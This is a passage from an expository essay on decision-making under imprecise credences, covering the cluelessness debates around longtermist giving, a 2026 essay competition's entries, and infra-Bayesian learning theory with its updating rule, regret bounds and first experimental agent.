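
−5α + 40(1 − α) = 40 − 45α

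which is more than 10 whenever α, the weight on the worst case, is below two thirds. Now let Grant A save one more life.

| Rule | A saves 10 | A saves 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | A | A |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 2/3 | Tie | A |
| Maximality | Either permitted | Either permitted |

The alpha-maxmin donor with α at two thirds is indifferent at first, so one extra life decides the choice. The donor who follows maximality doesn't rank the two grants as better, worse or equal, and the extra life doesn't change that. This insensitivity to small improvements is the usual sign that someone finds two options incomparable rather than equally good. In the example, Grant A would have to save more than 40 lives for maximality to require it.

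Ambiguity aversion gives a donor a reason to choose the predictable grant, whereas cluelessness leaves her with no reason to choose either grant over the other. Maximality permits Ellsberg's pattern of choices, which Mogensen counts in its favour. But it also permits the opposite pattern, so it can't explain why many people prefer the urn with known odds.

### Which credences are reasonable?

Greaves and MacAskill take up the complaint that the probabilities in their case for longtermism are arbitrary. They have some sympathy with it, but think that a reasonable person still couldn't choose numbers low enough to defeat their argument. To get a bad result for AI safety, they suppose that only 100 trillion future people are expected, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001 per cent, and that $1 billion of careful spending removes only 0.001 per cent of that chance. The expected benefit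 is then

10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10,000 lives

or 0.001 lives per $100, against 0.025 for bednets. They regard this combination of assumptions as unreasonable. Making any one of the three 25 times more favourable would bring AI safety level with bednets.

They give nearly the same answer to someone with imprecise credences, saying that no reasonable credal set contains even one probability function on which AI safety saves so few lives. They admit that this is less clear than the claim about a precise credence, and they are right to, because a person may think a probability function is a poor best guess without thinking the evidence rules it out.

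Their test case also assumes that the spending does some good, whereas complex cluelessness is about whether it does good or harm. They say it would be too pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. This is a fair reply to anyone who must settle on a single probability. But a defender of imprecise credences doesn't claim that the odds are equal, and needs only one probability function in the set on which the expected harm exceeds the expected good.

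Preventing extinction is harmful according to any credence function on which humanity's future is bad on balance. Greaves and MacAskill think that AI safety avoids this difficulty. In some of the catastrophes that worry them, civilisation survives for a very long time under the control of badly designed AI, and improving civilisation's prospects is valuable even if its future remains bad on balance.

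Gregory Lewis has proposed a reading of cluelessness without credal sets, in which the donor's credences are precise but fragile, meaning that a little more evidence or thought could change them a lot. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that further study would put Grant B's value at 40 lives or at −5. Her present estimate is 17.5, so she should prefer B to the 10 lives from Grant A. If she could do the study first, she would choose B after good news and A after bad news, for an average of 25. The study is therefore worth up to 7.5 lives to her. Because her credences are fragile, she has reason to investigate, but if she can't, she should follow her best guess.

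### The argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, rejects best guesses of this kind. In the comments on *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026), a post that opened an essay competition on the subject, he objects that adopting a precise credence about the far future means picking one number over many others for no reason. Lewis's donor, for example, had no evidence that favored treating the two results of her study as equally likely.

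DiGiovanni made a broader argument in a series of posts in 2025, and restates it in the summary *Cluelessness*. To prefer one action to another for the sake of the impartial good, a person must in some sense expect that an idealised version of herself, able to add up every consequence, would give it the higher expected value. If her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no grounds for expecting either action to have the higher value, or for expecting the two to be equal. Her understanding is that coarse for any pair of actions, because there are many possible consequences she has not considered in any detail. She is therefore never justified in preferring an action on impartial grounds.

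Greaves and MacAskill had already considered unawareness, using the example of longtermists in the Middle Ages who might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, because they had no idea how much good science would do. Greaves and MacAskill still think that an agent can add a catch-all state for "all the other possibilities" and maximise expected value as before. But the agent must then decide what that state is worth. Setting its value to zero assumes that the unknown benefits and harms balance exactly. DiGiovanni finds such symmetry implausible, since discovering one new consequence would change what a person should expect from the rest.

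The argument need not make every decision hopeless. DiGiovanni accepts that people's credences about almost everything are imprecise, but thinks the imprecision is usually too small to matter when they compare short-term effects. The argument also leaves other reasons for action in place, such as honesty and compassion. However, it is hard to say how much imprecision is too much, and the argument only works if there is too much in every comparison of total consequences.

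The competition drew 76 essays, and Aldred and Tremlett (2026) announced the winners in *Results* in August. The judges did not award the prize of up to $50,000 set aside for an exceptional entry, and they reported that the essays had not significantly changed their minds. Their report is only modest evidence that the argument withstood criticism, since the panel included both DiGiovanni and Mogensen.

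Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), which shared second place, criticises maximality. If all but one of the functions in a credal set favour an action, that one exception is enough to remove the donor's otherwise clear preference. Nobody can say exactly where the set ends, so her verdict may depend on an arbitrary choice of boundary. Vinding suggests measuring how strongly the set favours an option. One possible measure is the distance between the midpoints of the two ranges, divided by the sum of their half-widths. Grant B's range has a midpoint of 17.5 and a half-width of 22.5, so it beats Grant A by 7.5/22.5, or 0.33. If A saves 11 lives, the figure falls to 0.29, so small improvements count again.

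Comparing midpoints ranks options exactly as alpha-maxmin does with equal weights on the best and worst cases, and it has a similar drawback. Jesse Clifton, the third judge, objects that adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse the ranking. Vinding accepts this but replies that the reversal may be reasonable if the background shifts the two ranges differently. DiGiovanni's objection, which is harder to answer, is that the midpoints are hopelessly vague if the ends of the ranges are.

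The other second-placed essay, by an author using the name Impartial Partially, defends bracketing, a way of acting despite cluelessness. As the judges explain in *Results*, the donor sets aside the people for whom she can't tell whether her choice is better or worse, and adds up the effects on everyone else. That seems to favour bednets over wishes, because she can tell that children spared malaria benefit. But DiGiovanni thinks she can also identify future people whom the bednets would help and others whom they would harm. If so, she is again clueless about the balance.

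First prize went to Elliott Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026), which accepts imprecise credences and argues that they rule out more than people suppose. Imagine someone so clueless about a claim that her credence in it runs from below 1 per cent to above 99 per cent. She can take a bet that saves 100 lives if the claim is true, take a bet that saves 100 lives if it is false, or save one life for certain. Neither bet beats saving one life for certain on every probability function in her set. But if she tosses a fair coin to choose between the bets, she saves 50 lives in expectation on every function. As with Ellsberg's unknown urn, the coin turns ambiguity into risk.

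More generally, if there are finitely many options and the credal set is closed and convex, then for any option that is not best on any probability function in the set, some random mixture of the other options does better on every function. Thornley concludes that it is wrong to choose such an option, and right to choose one that is uniquely best on at least one function. A donor can find one of the latter by maximising expected value with the credences she would give if forced to name numbers, which is close to using the best guesses that DiGiovanni rejects.

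It is harder to identify which options to avoid. Thornley first proposed comparing an action with close alternatives. A $5 gift to Make-A-Wish seemed to fail this test, because reflection could hardly show that it is better than giving $4.99 or $5.01. When questioned, Thornley conceded that the test doesn't work, because an option can tie with its rivals without losing to them. Clifton also doubts that being best on one function counts for much, since the same action may be terrible on another. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one function, while leaving to campaign for a pause might be best on another.

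Clifton also objects that the donor's preference for tossing the coin disappears once it lands. Before the toss, she must prefer the plan of tossing it to saving one life for certain. Afterwards, whichever way it lands, she holds a single bet that she can't rank against the certain life. Thornley points out that the proposed rule never tells anyone to toss a coin, because a mixture is never uniquely best. But the argument that choosing the certain life is wrong still depends on her preference before the toss.

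## Infra-Bayesianism: worst-case choice and consistent updating

Clifton objects that the preference for Thornley's coin toss disappears once the coin lands, and this objection applies to maxmin agents too. They can make a plan, learn something the plan already allowed for, and no longer want to follow it. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning agents that combines maxmin with a way of updating meant to prevent this. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who work on the mathematics of AI alignment, introduced it in a series of posts in 2020. They now refer newcomers to Brittany Gelb's introduction, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025).

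### Hypotheses that leave something open

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to everything the learner might observe. The usual proofs that it will learn to act well assume that the truth is on the list. That is reasonable for a card game, but the physical world contains the learner and other agents that may be more complicated, so an exact model would take more computation than the learner has. Appel and Kosoy (2025) add in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that any family of distributions that included an exact description of physical law would be far too large to work with. If the truth isn't on the list, the learner may become confident in a false hypothesis and keep acting on it.

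Kosoy and Appel therefore use hypotheses that describe some features of the world and leave the rest ambiguous. In one of their examples, a household robot can use ordinary probabilities to predict how objects move, but it has only a set of possible distributions for people, who may react to what it did earlier. Each hypothesis is a credal set, and it is true if the real distribution always lies in the set. Several hypotheses can be true at once, some more informative than others. The robot needs to find a true hypothesis that is informative enough to act on, rather than the exact truth.

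The robot has no probabilities for the members of a set, so it can't average over them. Kosoy and Appel have it use maxmin instead, which picks the option with the highest guaranteed minimum expected utility. Such an agent makes Ellsberg's choices, and Gelb uses Ellsberg's unknown urn as an example of a credal set. But infra-Bayesians justify maxmin by the guarantee they want, rather than by a taste for known odds. Whenever a hypothesis is true, they want the agent to get at least a certain expected utility, however the ambiguous part turns out.

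### The three-colour urn with news

Suppose someone draws a ball from the three-colour urn and tells the bettor whether it is yellow. If it is, she wins whatever she does. If not, she has to name red or black, and she wins if she is right. A win is worth 1.

Let b be the probability of black, which could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The probability of yellow is then 2/3 − b. If she plans to name black whenever the ball isn't yellow, her chance of winning is

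b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3

and if she plans to name red, it is

1/3 + (2/3 − b) = 1 − b

which could be as low as 1/3. Maxmin therefore tells her to plan on black.

Now she hears that the ball is not yellow. The obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each member separately, which gives

p(red | not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + b) = 1 / (1 + 3b)

p(black | not yellow) = b / (1/3 + b) = 3b / (1 + 3b)

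As b goes from 0 to 2/3, the chance of red falls from 1 to 1/3, while the chance of black rises from 0 to 2/3. The worst-case chance is now 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so she switches to red. Her plan already allowed for the news she received, so her choices lack *dynamic consistency*, which means still wanting to follow a plan after receiving news it allowed for.

If she foresees this, she has a reason to avoid the news. If she hears it, she will name red, and her chance of winning could be as low as 1/3. If she names black without hearing it, her chance is exactly 2/3. She would therefore pay up to a third of the value of a win to stay ignorant. Al-Najjar and Weinstein objected to this behaviour in ambiguity-averse agents. An expected utility maximiser never has to pay to avoid the news, because she would be happy to follow her original plan after hearing it.

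Updating each member of the set separately goes wrong because it discards two facts. The first is the probability that each member gave to "not yellow", which ranged from one in three if b was 0 to certainty if b was 2/3. The second is how much each member implied she would win from yellow. When black was rare, yellow was common, so these winnings made black a safe choice. Once she knows that the ball isn't yellow, she considers only the risk that black is rare.

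### Carrying the yellow payoff forward

Kosoy and Appel keep both facts by replacing each probability distribution with an *affine measure*. This is a pair (λμ, k), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor and k is an offset, with neither λ nor k below zero. It gives an option f the value

λ · E_μ[f] + k

where E_μ[f] is the expected utility of f under μ. An *infradistribution* is, in simple cases, a set of affine measures, and the value of an option is the lowest value that any of them gives it. A credal set is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every k is 0.

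When the agent learns that an event L has happened, it makes two changes to each affine measure. It deletes the part of λμ outside L, without scaling the rest back up to a total of 1. It then adds to the offset whatever that deleted part would have contributed to its expected utility:

(λμ, k) → (λμ restricted to L, k + λ · E_μ[payoff where L fails])

Finally, it shifts and rescales all the affine measures together so that a sure payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a sure payoff of 1 is worth 1. This doesn't affect the ranking of options, and in the urn example it changes nothing.

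Once the bettor learns that the ball isn't yellow, each affine measure has a weight of 1/3 on red, a weight of b on black, and an offset of 2/3 − b, which was the weight on yellow. Naming red is then worth 1/3 + 2/3 − b, or 1 − b, and naming black is worth b + 2/3 − b, or 2/3. She made her plan using these same values, so she keeps to it.

| Worst-case value when yellow pays 1 | Name red | Name black |
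|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After "not yellow", each member updated separately | 1/3 | 0 |
| After "not yellow", yellow's payoff carried over | 1/3 | 2/3 |

With the scale factor but no offset, she would still have switched, because red would have been worth 1/3 on every affine measure and black only b. In general, a distribution that assigned the news a low probability gets a small scale factor. Without an offset, its values are all low, so it tends to become the worst case just because it predicted badly.

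To stay consistent, she must let her choice depend on what a yellow ball would have paid. If yellow pays nothing, the offset is 0, red is worth 1/3, and black could be worth 0, so she names red. Two bettors who have both just heard that the ball isn't yellow can therefore have the same evidence about the same urn and the same possible prizes, yet one names black and the other red because of a payoff that neither can now receive. Anyone who makes Ellsberg's choices must either accept this or break one of her two plans, because if she ignores payoffs that are no longer possible, she must choose the same colour in both cases.

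The offset also makes beliefs depend on goals. A Bayesian's updated credences depend only on their prior credences and the evidence. But two infra-Bayesians with different goals may end with different infradistributions even if they start with the same one and see the same evidence, because the update depends on what each would have gained from the events that did not happen.

A reader of the 2020 posts asked why an agent should defer to its past self in this way. Kosoy replied that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule. Appel asked what the reader thought of counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin, gets tails and asks you for $10. If the coin had come up heads, she would have paid you $100, provided she predicted that you would pay on tails. Being someone who pays is worth $45 on average before the toss, but once the coin has come up tails, paying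 just costs you $10.

Kosoy also argued that guarantees about learning are stated relative to the agent's prior, so an algorithm built to meet them should stay consistent with that prior. This seems right for a designer who must fix an agent's policy in advance. The argument is weaker for a person whose old plan now leaves her worse off, and Kosoy accepts that a different kind of update may be appropriate when the later self reasons better than the earlier one.

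### Is worst-case choice paralysing?

Consistent updating does not answer the older complaint that maxmin, also called maximising minimum expected utility (MMEU), is too timid. Nate Soares (2014), in *Knightian uncertainty: a rejection of the MMEU rule*, imagines a tennis match that has already been played. The bettor does not know who won and treats the question as ambiguous. Whichever player she picks may already have lost, so under maxmin she refuses to bet even at odds of a billion to one.

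She could remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin to decide whom to back, as with Ellsberg's unknown urn. If she updated each member of her set separately, she would withdraw the bet as soon as the coin landed. She would keep the bet under the infra-Bayesian update, because the offset includes what she stood to gain or lose had the coin landed the other way.

Coins don't help with Soares's broader charge, that a maxmin agent must play defensively forever, however well the world treats it. Readers of the 2020 posts had similar worries. One pointed out that in the worst case he would have a stroke within seconds, which is no basis for choosing a policy. Kosoy replied that an infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary prior probabilities over its hypotheses and applies maxmin only within each one. If hypothesis i has prior weight w_i and credal set C_i, the value of an option is

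V(f) = Σ w_i · (min over p in C_i of EU_p(f))

One hypothesis might set a low upper bound on the chance of a stroke, and an agent that learned this hypothesis would plan accordingly. In Kosoy's view, the agent assumes the worst only about things it cannot learn.

In Appel's example, an agent choosing between slot machines gives a 95 per cent probability to the machines working normally and 5 per cent to "anything could happen", including a meteor strike. The worst case under the second hypothesis is equally terrible whatever the agent does, so it lowers the value of every option by the same amount, and the agent plays as if the machines were sure to work normally. If the agent instead treated the meteor as ambiguous, with no probability attached, it would spend its time on whatever still had value in a doomed world, such as saying goodbye.

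Experience can also make such an agent bolder. Suppose it can bet on a stream of bits. On one hypothesis nothing is known about the odd-numbered bits, while on another they follow a pattern. Appel expects the agent to try a few bets and stop if it keeps losing, since this loses little if the bits are unpredictable and gains a lot if they follow the pattern. Similarly, Appel and Kosoy say that if an algorithm does well by their standard on every hypothesis in its class, its average reward in a friendly environment will be close to or above the best minimum that any true hypothesis guarantees. The agent can therefore take advantage of a friendly environment, but only if one of its hypotheses describes what makes it friendly.

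This answers much of the worry about paralysis, but it brings back prior probabilities. An infra-Bayesian agent can still be timid if its prior gives too much weight to hypotheses that leave a lot unspecified and its choices affect the worst case.

Soares has another objection, which the prior does not remove. Someone must open drawer A or drawer B of a box, without knowing which of two boxes it is. Drawer B pays $2 in the first box and $10 in the second. Drawer A loses $1,000 99 per cent of the time, but its small chance of a large prize gives it a higher expected value than drawer B even in the first box, which is the worse one. If she uses maxmin, treating the choice of box as ambiguous and the contents of the drawers as ordinary risk, she assumes she has the first box and picks drawer A. Most people would call that reckless. Soares concludes that an agent who uses maxmin is paranoid about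 one arbitrary part of her uncertainty and gambles freely on the rest. Someone who wants to avoid ruin should instead give ruin a very low utility and maximise expected utility.

This criticism seems correct if maxmin is meant as a form of general caution. Kosoy's case for the rule doesn't depend on caution, but it needs a reason to treat some uncertainty as ambiguity and the rest as risk. She suggests that the line could depend on the agent's computing power. One could start with a prior that favours simpler hypotheses but includes many that are too complex to compute with, then replace each hypothesis with a manageable credal set that contains it. This is less arbitrary than dividing ambiguity from risk by intuition, although many manageable sets will usually contain the same hypothesis.

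Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, liked the theory but saw nothing in it that required worst-case reasoning. As far as Shah could tell, best-case reasoning would give the same results if one adjusted the rest of the theory to match. Shah also did not think risk aversion was a good enough justification, since human risk aversion looks quite different from literal worst-case reasoning.

Kosoy answered that an agent gets a guarantee only by planning for the worst case, not the best. Suppose the agent has a learnable class of hypotheses and cares enough about the distant future that the utility it loses while learning becomes negligible. Then, whenever one of these hypotheses is true, the agent gets at least the expected utility guaranteed under that hypothesis. Kosoy also reported an unpublished theorem that almost any guarantee can be expressed in infra-Bayesian form, as maxmin over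 a suitable hypothesis.

Shah accepted the point about guarantees, but still wondered whether the sets describe the world or just rationalise an attitude to risk. For credal sets the answer is clear, because the set is a claim that the true distribution lies inside it. For infradistributions in general, Kosoy could offer only an analogy with fuzzy sets, to which a distribution can belong to some degree. Her argument gives a designer a good reason to want a high guaranteed minimum, but it doesn't show how much average performance to give up for one.

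### Regret bounds and a first implementation

*Regret* measures how much reward an agent loses because it has to learn. Here it is the reward the agent could have guaranteed itself if it had known the true hypothesis from the start, minus the reward it can expect while learning. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2025) proves a bound of this kind for repeated choices among options called arms. Each arm has a credal set over possible outcomes. The agent doesn't know this set in advance, and in each round an adversary may pick any distribution from it. In one of her examples, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. Total traffic from a neighbourhood is steady on average, but its division between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films showing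 and the lights themselves. For classes of hypotheses with a suitable linear structure, Kosoy gives an algorithm with a regret bound that grows roughly as √N over N rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds cuts the bound on average regret per round to about a tenth. She leaves open how much computation the algorithm needs.

Appel and Kosoy extend this to a much wider range of problems. They adapt the decision-estimation coefficient, which is roughly the regret an agent must risk on hypotheses that it can't yet distinguish from its best estimate. Their upper and lower bounds on regret differ, but are close enough to determine which classes of hypotheses allow regret to grow as the number of rounds raised to a power less than one. In one standard type of reinforcement learning problem, their bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, compared with the two-thirds power for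 the best earlier bound. Their algorithm forms its beliefs by imitating a prediction market. In the post announcing the result, *New paper: infra-Bayesian decision estimation theory*, Kosoy connects this to Garrabrant induction, a market-based method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The algorithm is not computationally efficient either.

Both papers compare the agent's reward with the best guaranteed reward. A stricter standard would be the best fixed choice in hindsight, but Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which regret by that standard must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

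In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) wrote the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. In one test it chose between two arms whose chances of paying out could change at every step. The first arm's chance was always between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It had lower worst-case regret than the Bayesian agents, but each of their priors put all its weight on one extreme combination of chances. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pick the second arm, since its average chance is 0.6 and the first arm's is 0.5.

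The agent would also stay with the second arm if the first kept paying more. This is sensible if an opponent might be setting a trap, but otherwise wasteful. If the agent had a second hypothesis on which the chances stay fixed, it could learn from the payouts.

A second experiment used two arms that paid out 70 and 30 per cent of the time. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also had some chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent treated whether the world was safe or risky as ambiguous, but assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was better. The Bayesian agents in the table were greedy, meaning they always took the arm with the higher expected reward.

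| Worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, and no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times that of the well-informed Bayesian, equivalent to taking the worse arm 99 times. So the advantage Aryal and colleagues found is protection against a bad prior. Whether that protection justifies the extra regret depends on how likely the prior is to be this wrong and how much harm the trap does. Their program handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems in which one choice doesn't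 affect the next, and the agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.
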